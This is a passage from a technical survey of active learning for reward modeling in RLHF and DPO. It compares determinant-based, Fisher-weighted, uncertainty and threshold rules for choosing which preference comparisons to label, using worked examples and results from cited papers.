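The falling scores are an example of submodularity, which means that adding a comparison to a longer list never helps more than adding it to a shorter one. For a function that is submodular and never decreases, a classical result guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of picks. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) requires λ, the multiple of the identity in the starting matrix, to exceed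 1, which keeps the log-determinant itself positive. Any positive λ is enough if the gain is measured from the starting matrix.

The guarantee also requires that each comparison's contribution stay fixed while the learner builds the list. It applies to the logarithm of the determinant, so the learner's list can still leave an ellipsoid with a much larger volume than the best list would. If the best list raises the log-determinant by 10, the ellipsoid's volume shrinks by a factor of 148. A list with 63% of that gain shrinks it by a factor of only 24.

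### Weighting each comparison by the variance of its label

So far every label has counted equally. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from a comparison also depends on how predictable the answer is. Differentiating the log-likelihood twice gives the Fisher information matrix,

F = ∑ᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The weight p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It peaks at 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain. Shen and colleagues compare a query with a nearly certain outcome to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

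A Fisher-weighted rule scores each candidate by p(1 − p) · zᵀF⁻¹z. If F, the information collected so far, is diag(10, 1), the four comparisons score as follows.

| Comparison | Unweighted score | p(1 − p) | Fisher-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| B | 2.475 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| C | 1.025 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The unweighted rule picks B, and the Fisher-weighted rule picks C. B has the longer difference vector, but the current model gives its first response a 95% chance of winning, so the label would probably only confirm the prediction.

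With weights, the equivalence theorem still holds, but for p(1 − p) · zᵀF⁻¹z. A design that maximises the determinant of the Fisher matrix therefore may not minimise the largest variance of a predicted reward difference.

### The weights depend on the answer

To compute p(1 − p), the learner needs the reward function that it is trying to learn. It usually uses its current estimate instead, but that estimate may be wrong where the learner most needs information. In the example, the second weight has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If its true value is −1, the difference for B is 1.5, not the predicted 3. B's correct score is then 0.37 and C's is 0.26, so the learner should have picked B.

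Statisticians have met this problem in many other experiments. Bu, Majumdar and Yang (2019), in *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models*, describe three solutions. A locally optimal design assumes particular values for the parameters. A Bayesian design averages the criterion over a prior distribution, which takes more computation. A substitute that takes less computation averages the Fisher matrix over the prior first and then maximises the determinant of the average. If the learner treats its current belief as the prior and averages p(1 − p) in this way, B scores 0.179 and C scores 0.182, so the clear preference for C almost disappears.

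A learner that receives labels as it goes can also re-estimate the weights after each answer or batch. Early mistakes then matter less, but the annotators have to work in rounds. An unweighted design avoids the problem by ignoring the weights. The loss from ignoring them grows with the range of the rewards. If no two responses differ in reward by more than 2, every weight lies between 0.105 and 0.25, so the largest is at most 2.4 times the smallest. If the differences reach 4, this ratio can be as high as 14.

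### Plans made before any labels arrive

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) use an unweighted design to choose the whole dataset in advance. They argue that waiting for an annotator's answer before choosing the next pair is impractical. Their method takes a pool of prompts, each with several responses, and lists the difference vectors of all pairs that share a prompt. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm gives each pair a share of the labels, and the learner fits a reward model once, after all the labels are collected.

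Scheid and colleagues measure simple regret, the gap in reward between the best choice and the final one, on the worst prompt. They prove an upper bound of about d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and T is the number of labels. They also prove that, for some pools and reward functions, every method has a regret of at least a constant times d/√T, so no selection rule can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it adapts to the labels.

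The two bounds are far apart in absolute terms, however, with a constant of 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower one. Both results assume at least d² labels. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 for Mistral 7B, so the theory would require about 590,000 and 16.8 million labels. Scheid and colleagues put the usual size of a preference dataset at 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons. The guarantee therefore covers a reward model with a few dozen or a few hundred features, but not one that uses a modern model's last layer unchanged.

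Planning in advance also requires having the whole pool at the start. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order, no method can guarantee that regret shrinks. Their example has two perpendicular features. All prompts but the last allow comparisons only along the first feature, and the last prompt depends only on the second. The earlier labels therefore give almost no information about the last prompt, however many the learner has collected. Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem in their batch methods by assuming that contexts come from a fixed distribution.

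An annotator may also rank more than two responses at once. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to this case in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. Each query is a list of K responses to one question, and it adds the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs in the list to the design matrix. A list of four responses gives six difference vectors, which the learner must take together or not at all. They prove that the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem still holds for these lists, with the same value d and the same limit of d(d+1)/2 on the number of different queries.

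Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm, Dope, computes the optimal share of queries for each list, draws lists in those proportions and fits a model to the rankings. They bound its largest squared prediction error by about d²/n after n queries. Random sampling cannot match this when one direction is rare, as in the example of Zanette and colleagues. If all but one of L pairs have the same difference vector, the same proof gives random sampling a bound of about dL/n, which is L/d times as large. In experiments on question-answering data, Dope ordered more pairs of answers correctly than the alternatives they tried.

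### Updating the design as labels arrive

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapt the Fisher-weighted rule to DPO. They assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features of the last layer, up to a normalising term that cancels in comparisons. The probability that DPO assigns to a preference is then

p = σ(τ(θᵀz − b)),

where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy and b is the reference policy's own log-odds of producing the first response instead of the second. The Fisher matrix is the usual one multiplied by τ². The reference policy affects only the weights p(1 − p), by shifting the point at which a comparison counts as evenly matched.

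The algorithm, ADPO, refits θ to the labels so far, requests a label for the comparison that would raise the determinant most, and repeats. In the experiments, Kveton and colleagues saved computation by refitting only when the number of labels had doubled and by scoring only 256 randomly chosen candidates at each step. A second version, ADPO+, is for data that are already labeled. It estimates θ from all the labels and then selects a subset to train on, which saves computation but not annotation.

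Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in the predicted log-odds falls at a rate of about d/√n. Their analysis, unlike earlier ones, allows each comparison to be labeled only once. To do so, they assume that the pool is diverse enough for the remaining comparisons to substitute for those already used, and they do not bound how far a real pool might fall short of this assumption.

The first experiment turned two image-classification datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, into 65,536 simulated comparisons with 384 features each. On CIFAR-10, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to match the maximum log-odds error of random selection with 32,768. This fourfold reduction is in training data, not in labels, because ADPO+ had seen every label. ADPO, which had to request its labels, had a lower maximum error than an unweighted design or random selection at larger budgets and was never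 worse than either.

The second experiment used two language models, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Phi-3, and 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset called Nectar. ADPO+ gave the preferred responses the highest likelihood, and ADPO was among the best three of five methods at larger budgets. But no method was clearly best at predicting which response would win. Kveton and colleagues suggest this is because many responses were too similar in quality. The small pool also makes the selection rules harder to compare, because any two rules that each choose 4,096 of the 5,000 comparisons must share at least 3,192 of their choices.

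Schlaginhaufen and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which annotators compare trajectories, such as two recordings of a robot at work. The features of a trajectory are the discounted sum of the features of its steps. The learner cannot simply pick two trajectories from a list, because it has to find policies that produce them. Its method separates this search from the choice of queries:

1. Draw a random reward function from the current belief and train a policy to maximise it.
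2. Run this policy and a reference policy once each, and store the two trajectories as a candidate pair.
3. Repeat until labelling every stored pair would multiply the determinant by a fixed factor.
4. Greedily select pairs from the store until the determinant reaches the value it would have had if annotators had labelled every pair once.
5. Send the selected pairs to the annotators, refit the reward and begin a new batch.

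The annotators can work in parallel because they receive each batch together. The selection can also stop early, since a few well-chosen pairs may raise the determinant as much as all the stored pairs would. Over T rounds with d features, the number of batches grows only as d log T. Cumulative regret is at most about √(κd³T), where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). If rewards can differ by up to 4, κ is about 57. The factor κ arises because the labels are preferences rather than numerical rewards. Fisher weights would remove it from the confidence ellipsoid, but in earlier work it reappeared in the regret bound. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore use the unweighted matrix, which takes less computation to update.

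Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, achieving regret of order √T requires a number of queries proportional to T, so no method can reduce the number of queries in every problem. They tested their method on a simple simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, with preferences computed from the task's reward rather than given by people. Over ten runs, the version with optimal design reached the highest reward with far fewer queries than the version that labelled every pair.

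### Choosing the annotator too

The Fisher matrix can also show whom to ask. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the parameter βⱼ, which measures how closely annotator j follows the reward, a separate value for each topic. They call it the annotator's rationality. If annotator j prefers the first response with probability p = σ(βⱼθᵀz), the comparison contributes

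βⱼ² p(1 − p) zzᵀ

to the Fisher matrix. Their method computes the determinant for every combination of comparison and annotator and chooses the best.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational annotator is not always the best one. A higher βⱼ raises the first factor but lowers the second, because a more consistent annotator gives more predictable answers. Suppose the true reward difference is 3. An annotator with β = 1 contributes 0.045 times zzᵀ, and one with β = 2 contributes 0.010 times zzᵀ. If the difference is 1, the figures are 0.20 and 0.42, so the more rational annotator is better. The contribution is largest when β times the reward difference is about 2.4, where the annotator picks the better response 92% of the time. An annotator who always picks the better response reveals which one is better but not by how much, and estimating θ requires the size of the difference.

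In the long run, the method estimates θ as precisely as the best possible design would, as measured by the determinant. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the designs of Mukherjee and colleagues and of Scheid and colleagues, which omit p(1 − p) and so need not be optimal. They tested all of these in a simulation with 5 features, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels drawn from 10,000 candidates. They then used PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot responses, with 5,000 labels and 3,072 features from the language model Gemma 7B. For each question, the fitted reward model picked one of two to four responses, and the last two columns of the table give the average human score of its picks.

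| What the learner selects | Error in θ, simulation | Human score, batches of 50 | Human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only, Fisher-weighted | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons only, unweighted | 1.84 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, selecting the comparisons helped more than selecting the annotators, and Fisher weights helped further. On the human data, however, choosing comparisons by the Fisher determinant while assigning annotators at random did slightly worse than choosing both at random. Choosing both actively did best, beating random selection by 1.0 point with batches of 50 and by 0.5 with batches of 100. Liu and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant. But the score for random selection, which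 does not use the batch size, still differed by almost 0.6 between the two batch sizes, so the smaller gain is no larger than the variation between sets of runs.

The method also requires every annotator's rationality on every topic as an input. For PRISM, Liu and colleagues grouped the annotators into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics, then estimated the rationalities from preference data. A new project would have to buy such data first, which random sampling doesn't require.

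### A benchmark of eight rules

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these rules on language-model data. They used responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. A stronger reward model replaced the annotators. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers, whose input was the language model's embedding of a prompt and response. To apply the linear theory, they treated the output of the last hidden layer as the features φ and recomputed them after each round of training.

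Each round began with 500 random prompts with ten responses each. This gives 45 pairs per prompt and 22,500 in all, from which the experimenters drew 20,000 at random as candidates. A rule then chose 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 of them for labelling, and the network was trained again on all the labels so far. Besides random selection, the rules were:

- the determinant of the Fisher matrix for the new batch alone
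- the same determinant with the information from earlier batches included
- the unweighted determinant
- entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5
- maximum difference, which picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference
- a coreset method, which looks for a small subset that gives nearly the same fit as the full data
- BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a whole batch with a Bayesian neural network.

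In the running example, entropy sampling picks A, the unweighted determinant picks B, the Fisher determinant picks C, and maximum difference picks D.

Finding the batch with the largest determinant is too slow to do exactly, so Shen and colleagues approximated it. For each comparison, they computed how fast the determinant of the whole candidate pool would fall if that comparison lost a little weight, and they chose the comparisons with the largest effect. This takes one pass over the pool. Unlike greedy selection, it does not lower a comparison's score after choosing a near-copy of it, although comparisons in directions that are common in the pool start with low scores.

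They judged each reward model on 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses each. One measure was the rank correlation between the model's ordering of the responses and the stronger model's. The other was the stronger model's reward for the response that the trained model ranked first. On both datasets and with all three language models, the two Fisher rules did best on both measures and varied less across the five random seeds than the other rules. The unweighted determinant favours only variety and entropy sampling favours only close contests, so their weaker results suggest that a good query needs both.

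The Fisher rules also worked better with smaller batches, which let the learner correct its plug-in estimates more often. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes, but frequent updates would take much more compute if each one meant retraining a full language model.

Shen and colleagues then allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. Most results improved regardless of the selection rule, and entropy sampling gained the most. Each round then has millions of candidate pairs instead of 22,500, and their difference vectors point in more directions because features of the prompt no longer cancel. But the stronger reward model scores every response on one scale, so it can compare a recipe with an answer about tax. People may find such comparisons much harder, which the experiment did not test.

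### Changing features and irrelevant directions

The theory assumes that the features stay fixed while the learner estimates θ. When developers train a whole reward model or policy, the features change, and a direction that earlier labels covered well may not mean the same thing after the next update. Recomputing the features each round, as Shen and colleagues did, partly addresses this but still depends on good embeddings. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing z with the gradient of the predicted reward difference with respect to all the trainable parameters, which equals z when the model is linear. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, 2026) uses the language model itself as the reward model for selection, with a criterion derived for non-linear rewards, and reports better results than earlier methods on several models and preference datasets. If the features cannot express what people prefer, however, the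 reward estimate remains biased no matter which queries the learner chooses.

The determinant also counts every direction equally, whether or not it affects any decision. Suppose there are ten perpendicular difference vectors of equal length, and only two of them affect which response ranks first. An unweighted D-optimal design gives each direction a tenth of the labels. Splitting all the labels equally between the two relevant directions would make the variance in those directions five times smaller. Similarly, in the four-comparison example, the unweighted optimal design with no earlier labels puts half of its labels on D. If the true weights are (2, 0), the first response in D wins 98% of the time, so few of those labels are needed to find out which response is better.

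*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) addresses this by optimising the design for the policy that the comparisons will produce. Its experiments use a known reward function, so they can include both an ideal design computed from the true θ and a plug-in design computed from an initial guess. These are compared with uniform sampling and with a heuristic that favours responses the reference policy is likely to generate. The results indicate that likely responses do not necessarily make the most informative comparisons, and that an optimised design better targets the directions that matter for the policy. But those directions depend on the unknown reward, so the plug-in problem arises again, and a learner with a poor first guess may neglect a direction that turns out to matter.

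## Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

The determinant measures how much a label would add to knowledge of the whole reward function. Many active learning methods use a simpler score, the uncertainty about the comparison itself. But researchers use "uncertainty" for several different quantities, which can lead to opposite choices.

### Three rules with one name

Entropy sampling picks the comparison whose predicted preference probability p is closest to 0.5, where the entropy of the label, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is highest. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is the comparison with the smallest predicted reward difference, |θ̂ᵀz|. Papers often call this rule "uncertainty sampling".

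The confidence-width rule picks the comparison whose reward difference has the widest confidence interval, meaning the largest zᵀV⁻¹z. If all labels are equally noisy, that comparison also increases det V the most, so for a single query the unweighted determinant rule picks the same one. Das and colleagues use a version with the Fisher matrix in place of V.

A threshold rule determines whether the learner requests a label for a comparison. Under the simplest rule, the learner requests one only while the interval for the difference in reward between the two responses contains zero, because either response could then be the better one.

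Here are the four comparisons from the running example, with intervals that extend two standard deviations on each side of the prediction.

| Comparison | Entropy of the label (bits) | Half-width of the interval | Interval for the reward difference | Contains zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 to 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.28 | 3.15 | −0.15 to 6.15 | Yes |
| C | 0.84 | 2.02 | −1.02 to 3.02 | Yes |
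| D | 0.13 | 1.26 | 2.74 to 5.26 | No |

Entropy sampling picks comparison A. The two responses in A have almost the same features, so the probability of either label is close to 1/2 under any plausible weights, and the label reveals little about them. Adding p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix diag(10, 1) lowers the variance of the second weight by 1% for A, 9% for B and 16% for C. Entropy sampling also cannot distinguish label noise from epistemic uncertainty, because it uses only the predicted probability.

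The width rule picks B, and a threshold rule would request labels for A, B and C but not for D.

### Subtracting the predicted difference

Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that an interval's width is a poor guide to preferences because it does not depend on where the interval lies. A wide interval entirely above zero leaves no doubt about which response is better, while a narrow interval around zero still leaves doubt.

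They assume that the goal is to predict the better response correctly in every comparison. They object to simple regret because it ignores the order of the responses below the best one.

Let D(z) be the half-width of the interval. Zhao and Jun define the remaining uncertainty of a comparison as the amount by which D(z) must shrink before the interval excludes zero. The interval runs from θ̂ᵀz − D(z) to θ̂ᵀz + D(z), so this amount is

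min{ D(z) − θ̂ᵀz, D(z) + θ̂ᵀz } = D(z) − |θ̂ᵀz|.

Under their greedy rule, the learner obtains a label for the highest-scoring comparison, refits the model and repeats. The D(z) term favours comparisons that the width rule would pick, and the other term favours those that entropy sampling would pick. In the example, A scores 0.40, B scores 0.15, C scores 1.02 and D scores −2.74, so the learner selects C.

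The Fisher-weighted determinant also picks C, but the two rules rank different comparisons second. The Fisher rule ranks B well above A, while Zhao and Jun's rule ranks A above B because A's winner is less certain. However, labeling A would lower the variance of A's predicted difference by only 1%, while labeling C would lower it by 16%. The greedy rule doesn't account for this because it uses only each comparison's own interval, not how much a label would narrow the others.

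The rule can also use many queries on near-ties. It keeps querying a comparison until its interval excludes zero, which never happens if the two responses are equally good. Zhao and Jun avoid this case by assuming that every true difference is nonzero, but a very small difference can still use up most of the budget. That may be worthwhile if the goal is an accurate ranking, but choosing between two almost equally good responses hardly affects simple regret.

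### Dividing the budget by how close each contest is

Zhao and Jun also give a design that does account for what one comparison reveals about another. Let π give each comparison a share of the labels, and let F(π) = ∑ π(z) p(1 − p) zzᵀ be the resulting Fisher matrix per label. After n labels, the error in a predicted difference is, up to logarithms and constants, at most √(zᵀF(π)⁻¹z / n). The model predicts the right winner if this error is smaller than the true difference |θᵀz|. The hardest comparison is therefore the one with the largest ratio of the two, and the best design minimises

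max over z of zᵀF(π)⁻¹z / (θᵀz)².

The smallest achievable value, ρ*, is roughly the number of labels this design needs. A G-optimal design omits the denominator, so it targets the same precision on one-sided comparisons as on close ones. The maximum is taken over every comparison whose winner the model must predict, but the labels can go to any comparison in the pool, so labels on one comparison can be used to predict the winner of another.

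The denominator can matter a lot. Suppose there are d comparisons with perpendicular difference vectors of length 1, so a label for one gives no information about the others. The true reward difference is 1 in all but the last, where it is a small number ε. The number of labels needed to find the winner of a comparison is proportional to one over the square of its reward difference, so the last comparison needs about 1/ε² labels and each of the others needs only a few.

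The width rule narrows all the intervals at about the same rate. By the time it has settled the last comparison, it has used about 1/ε² labels on each one, or d/ε² in total. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule stops selecting a comparison once its interval excludes zero, so it needs only about d + 1/ε² labels. With ten comparisons and ε = 0.1, the totals are 1,000 and 110, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random sampling also spreads its labels evenly, so it would need about as many as the width rule.

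The example favors the greedy rule because only one comparison is close and the comparisons don't overlap. If all ten differences were equally small, both rules would need about d/ε² labels.

### The distance from the lower bound

The ideal design depends on θ, so a real learner has to approximate it in stages:

1. Label a set of comparisons from a G-optimal design to get a rough estimate of θ.
2. Compute a design for the comparisons that are still unsettled, using the current estimate in place of θ.
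3. Label the chosen comparisons, refit the model, and settle every comparison whose predicted difference exceeds the current precision.
4. Halve the precision and return to step 2 until no unsettled comparisons remain.
5. Collect new labels for all the comparisons chosen in step 2, and fit the final model to these labels alone.

Step 5 doubles the number of answers the main stage must collect. Zhao and Jun need it because their confidence bound applies only when the learner chose its comparisons without seeing the answers it fits to.

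They also prove a lower bound. Consider any method that, whatever the reward function, predicts every winner correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. To do so, it must collect enough labels to distinguish the true weights from any others that would reverse a winner. This takes at least T log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, where T measures how hard the two are to tell apart. If no true difference exceeds B, then

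T ≥ 8σ(B)(1 − σ(B)) · ρ*.

The factor in front of ρ* is 1.57 when B = 1 and 0.14 when B = 4, so with B = 4, ρ* could be up to seven times as large as T.

This comparison covers only the leading term of the method's label count. The other terms grow at least as fast as d², and their constants are large. For a problem that Zhao and Jun simulated, with 15 features and 100 comparisons, the formula for step 1 gives more than six million labels at a 5% chance of failure. The version they tested on that problem used 75 labels for this step and fitted its model to all the labels collected, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The theory is more useful for deciding how to allocate labels than for estimating how many a project would need.

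### Tests against random sampling and other rules

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They represented each response by its embedding from Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and trained only a linear reward model on these embeddings. The learner chose 50 comparisons at a time. They compared the greedy rule with random sampling, entropy sampling, the width rule of Das and colleagues, a D-optimal design, and selective sampling, which goes through the comparisons in random order and takes the first whose lower confidence bound is below a threshold.

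Over 50 runs with different splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five. The D-optimal design did well early and then improved little, while entropy sampling started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun attribute the D-optimal design's plateau to its not using the answers. But their formula for the design weights each comparison by p(1 − p) under the current estimate, which depends on the answers, so the reason for the plateau is unclear.

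Another test measured how well the reward models choose among new responses. Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, each reward model picked one, and two larger reward models scored the picks. Zhao and Jun report the greedy rule's advantage as a percentage of the other rule's gain over random picks. If another rule's picks score 1.0 above random picks and the greedy rule's score 1.1 above, the advantage is 10%. The greedy rule had an advantage over all five alternatives at three label budgets and with both scoring models. The gains over the D-optimal design were among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

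The simulated problem tested the staged design instead of the greedy rule. Of its 100 comparisons, 60 had reward differences between 0.61 and 1.00. The other 40 had differences of at most 0.09, so the better response won only 51% to 52% of the time. These 40 also shared one direction besides that of θ. After about 10,000 labels and after 20,000, the design had settled more comparisons than random sampling or any other rule tested.

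Entropy sampling did much worse than every other method, including random sampling. It used its labels on the 40 close comparisons and left the intervals wide in the directions that only the other 60 could give information about. A comparison counts as "settled" here when the predicted difference exceeds its estimated half-width. The design is built to achieve this, so the share of winners predicted correctly would have been a more neutral measure. The budget also allowed an average of 200 labels per comparison, whereas most preference datasets have one or a few.

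### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

All the rules so far assume a fixed labeling budget. A system that serves a stream of users must answer every request, but it can decide each time whether to ask for feedback. It aims to minimize both the regret from poor answers and the number of labels it requests.

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a method in which the learner keeps the set of all preference functions consistent with the answers so far, up to a tolerance. When a new context arrives, the learner finds the best action under each function. If the same action is best under all of them, it plays that action without requesting a comparison. Otherwise, it picks two of the candidate actions and requests a comparison between them.

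Sekhari and colleagues' learner requests labels less often than one designed to settle every comparison. Suppose one response is known to beat fifteen others, but the ranking of those fifteen is unknown. Zhao and Jun's rule would keep requesting comparisons among the fifteen, while Sekhari and colleagues' learner would stop.

The guarantees depend on Δ, the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other in any context. They also depend on the eluder dimension d, which measures how many times the answer to a new query can be hard to predict from all the earlier answers. For linear functions, d is roughly the number of features. Over T rounds, regret is of order min{√T, d/Δ} and the number of queries is of order min{T, d²/Δ²}, leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of actions. When Δ is large, both totals almost stop growing as T increases. When Δ is very small, the learner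 may query in every round, but its regret still grows no faster than √T. The method does not need Δ as an input.

The number of actions is especially important for language models, which can write any number of responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2025) point out that with A actions, Sekhari and colleagues' regret bound contains a factor of A² and their query bound contains a factor of A³, which is a million for 100 candidate responses.

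Ji and colleagues remove these factors by assuming linear rewards and using a threshold on width. In each round, their learner picks a random action as a baseline and finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound on its advantage over that baseline. It requests a comparison only if the width √(zᵀV⁻¹z) exceeds a threshold Γ.

The elliptical potential lemma bounds the number of queries. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared widths of the labelled comparisons add up to at most about d, so at most about d/Γ² of them can have widths above the threshold Γ. Ji and colleagues set Γ to about Δ/√d, which gives a bound of about d²/Δ² queries.

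In rounds without a query, the regret is at most twice the width multiplied by the confidence radius, and the choice of Γ keeps this bound below Δ. Every suboptimal action has regret of at least Δ, so the learner must have played an optimal action in these rounds. All the regret therefore comes from the rounds with queries, and it adds up to order d²/Δ. With ten features and Δ = 0.1, the number of queries is of order 10,000, and halving Δ quadruples it.

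Unlike Sekhari and colleagues' method, this one requires the value of Δ to set its threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but in a live system each trial would need its own labels. They defend the assumption that Δ is above zero by noting that people cannot perceive very small differences in quality, so nearly equal responses can count as equally good. In UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with scores from 0 to 10, the smallest gap is 0.5.

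### Thresholds on confidence instead of width

Widths are hard to compute for a large neural network, so practical systems often apply the threshold to the model's own confidence. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) does this for ordinary contextual bandits. The learner computes the entropy of its policy, −∑ π(a) log π(a), and consults an expert whenever the entropy exceeds a threshold λ. The expert either recommends actions or penalises the learner for choosing an action that is not on the recommended list, rather than comparing two actions.

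Their regret bound has two parts. If the learner asks in a fraction p of T rounds and the expert is right with probability q, regret is of order

√((1 − p)T·A·log T) + pT(1 − q)/(1 − q + log T),

where A is the number of actions. Asking more often reduces the first part. Unless the expert is always right, however, the second part grows almost in proportion to T, so frequent questions to an unreliable expert can be worse than none.

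Seraj and colleagues tested the rule with seven learning algorithms on three datasets in which each item has several correct labels, using those labels to simulate the expert. They report large improvements from few queries, even with imperfect experts. But a policy's entropy does not measure epistemic uncertainty. A learner that has found two equally good treatments and alternates between them has high entropy, so it would keep consulting the expert even though it has nothing left to learn.

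Ji and colleagues make a similar substitution when they adapt their method to DPO. Their practical algorithm, ADPO (unrelated to Kveton and colleagues' method of the same name), requests a label when the predicted reward difference is at most γ. This is entropy sampling with a threshold. With γ = 1.3, the algorithm requests a label when the model gives its favoured response less than a 79% chance of winning. In the running example, it would select A and C, whereas a width threshold of 1 would select B and C. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover this version.

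Their algorithm also trains on the comparisons it skips. For each one, it labels the response the model ranks higher as the winner and treats this "pseudo-label" as if an annotator had supplied it.

### What produced the gain in the DPO experiments

Ji and colleagues trained Zephyr-Beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. They compared their method with DPO on all the labels and with two other active methods. Mehta and colleagues' method selects data by the model's variance, and Muldrew and colleagues' method uses predicted reward differences. The table gives the average score on three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag), the MT-Bench conversation score out of ten, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

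| Training | Labels used | Multiple-choice average | MT-Bench | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 59.79 | 6.39 | 4.59 |
| DPO on all labels | 62,000 | 62.80 | 7.41 | 13.57 |
| Muldrew and colleagues | 30,000 | 62.89 | 6.80 | 10.08 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 28,000 | 63.28 | 6.64 | 11.89 |
| Ji and colleagues | 16,000 | 65.88 | 7.20 | 12.67 |

With about a quarter of the labels, the threshold method scored 3.1 points higher than full DPO on the multiple-choice benchmarks and slightly lower on the two conversational ones. More than three quarters of the multiple-choice gain came from TruthfulQA. On a second model, Zephyr-Gemma, the method used 3,652 labels instead of 6,751. It averaged 67.24 on the multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 64.67 for full DPO, and also beat full DPO on both conversational benchmarks.

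The pseudo-labels seem to account for most of the improvement. When Ji and colleagues dropped the skipped comparisons instead of pseudo-labelling them, the multiple-choice average fell to 62.90 with 34,000 labels, almost exactly full DPO's score. Only 76% of the roughly 44,000 pseudo-labels agreed with the dataset's labels.

Random sampling can match full DPO with half the labels, so a match by active selection without pseudo-labels doesn't show that selection helps. In the first version of their paper, Ji, He and Gu (2024) include a checkpoint of ordinary DPO, without active selection, after 35,700 labels. Its average over six benchmarks was 58.60, compared with 57.29 before training and 58.66 after all 62,000 labels, so 58% of the labels gave 96% of the gain. Threshold selection without pseudo-labels scored slightly lower, between 58.44 and 58.50, despite using more labels (38,000 to 43,000).

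With pseudo-labels, the method averaged 59.01 in that version. It beat full DPO on ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag but lost on the mathematics, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning benchmarks. The main results of the 2025 version keep the three benchmarks on which it had won and add conversational ones. In the earlier version, a lower threshold, which left 16,000 labels, reduced the mathematics score to 20.4, from 27.9 before any preference training. The later version trains the model differently, so its mathematics score may not fall in the same way. Neither version tests pseudo-labels with randomly chosen labels, which would show whether selection improves the results.

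### Choosing the prompt as well as the responses

When each prompt in the pool has only one pair of responses, as in Zhao and Jun's formulation and Ji and colleagues' data, choosing a comparison also means choosing a prompt. When the learner has many responses per prompt, the two choices are separate, and most methods take the prompt as given and choose only the responses.

Mehta and colleagues instead let the learner choose the context (in RLHF, the prompt) along with the two actions. Zhao and Jun describe this 2023 work as one of the first formal treatments of active learning for RLHF. Its guarantee limits the reward lost on the worst prompt, where the chosen response falls furthest short of the best one. Choosing prompts helps with this goal because a learner that only reacts to incoming prompts may rarely see the kind it handles worst. Scheid and colleagues' impossibility result for prompts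 in arbitrary order is an extreme case of this problem.

For language models, Mehta and colleagues estimate uncertainty with dropout. The model computes the log-probabilities of a response several times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and the variance of the results is the uncertainty estimate. Ji and colleagues consider this inefficient because each candidate needs several passes through the model. When they tested the method with Zephyr-Beta, it did worse than full DPO on both conversational benchmarks. With Zephyr-Gemma, it used 62% of the labels and scored higher than full DPO on MT-Bench (5.96 to 5.72) but slightly lower on AlpacaEval.

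### Measuring width with the model's own gradients

Another way to get a width from a language model is to use gradients. In DPO, the policy defines a reward for every response, and the gradient of this reward shows how the reward would change with each parameter. *ActiveDPO* replaces the difference vector z with the difference between the two responses' gradients, g₁ − g₂, and picks the comparison with the largest

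(g₁ − g₂)ᵀV⁻¹(g₁ − g₂),

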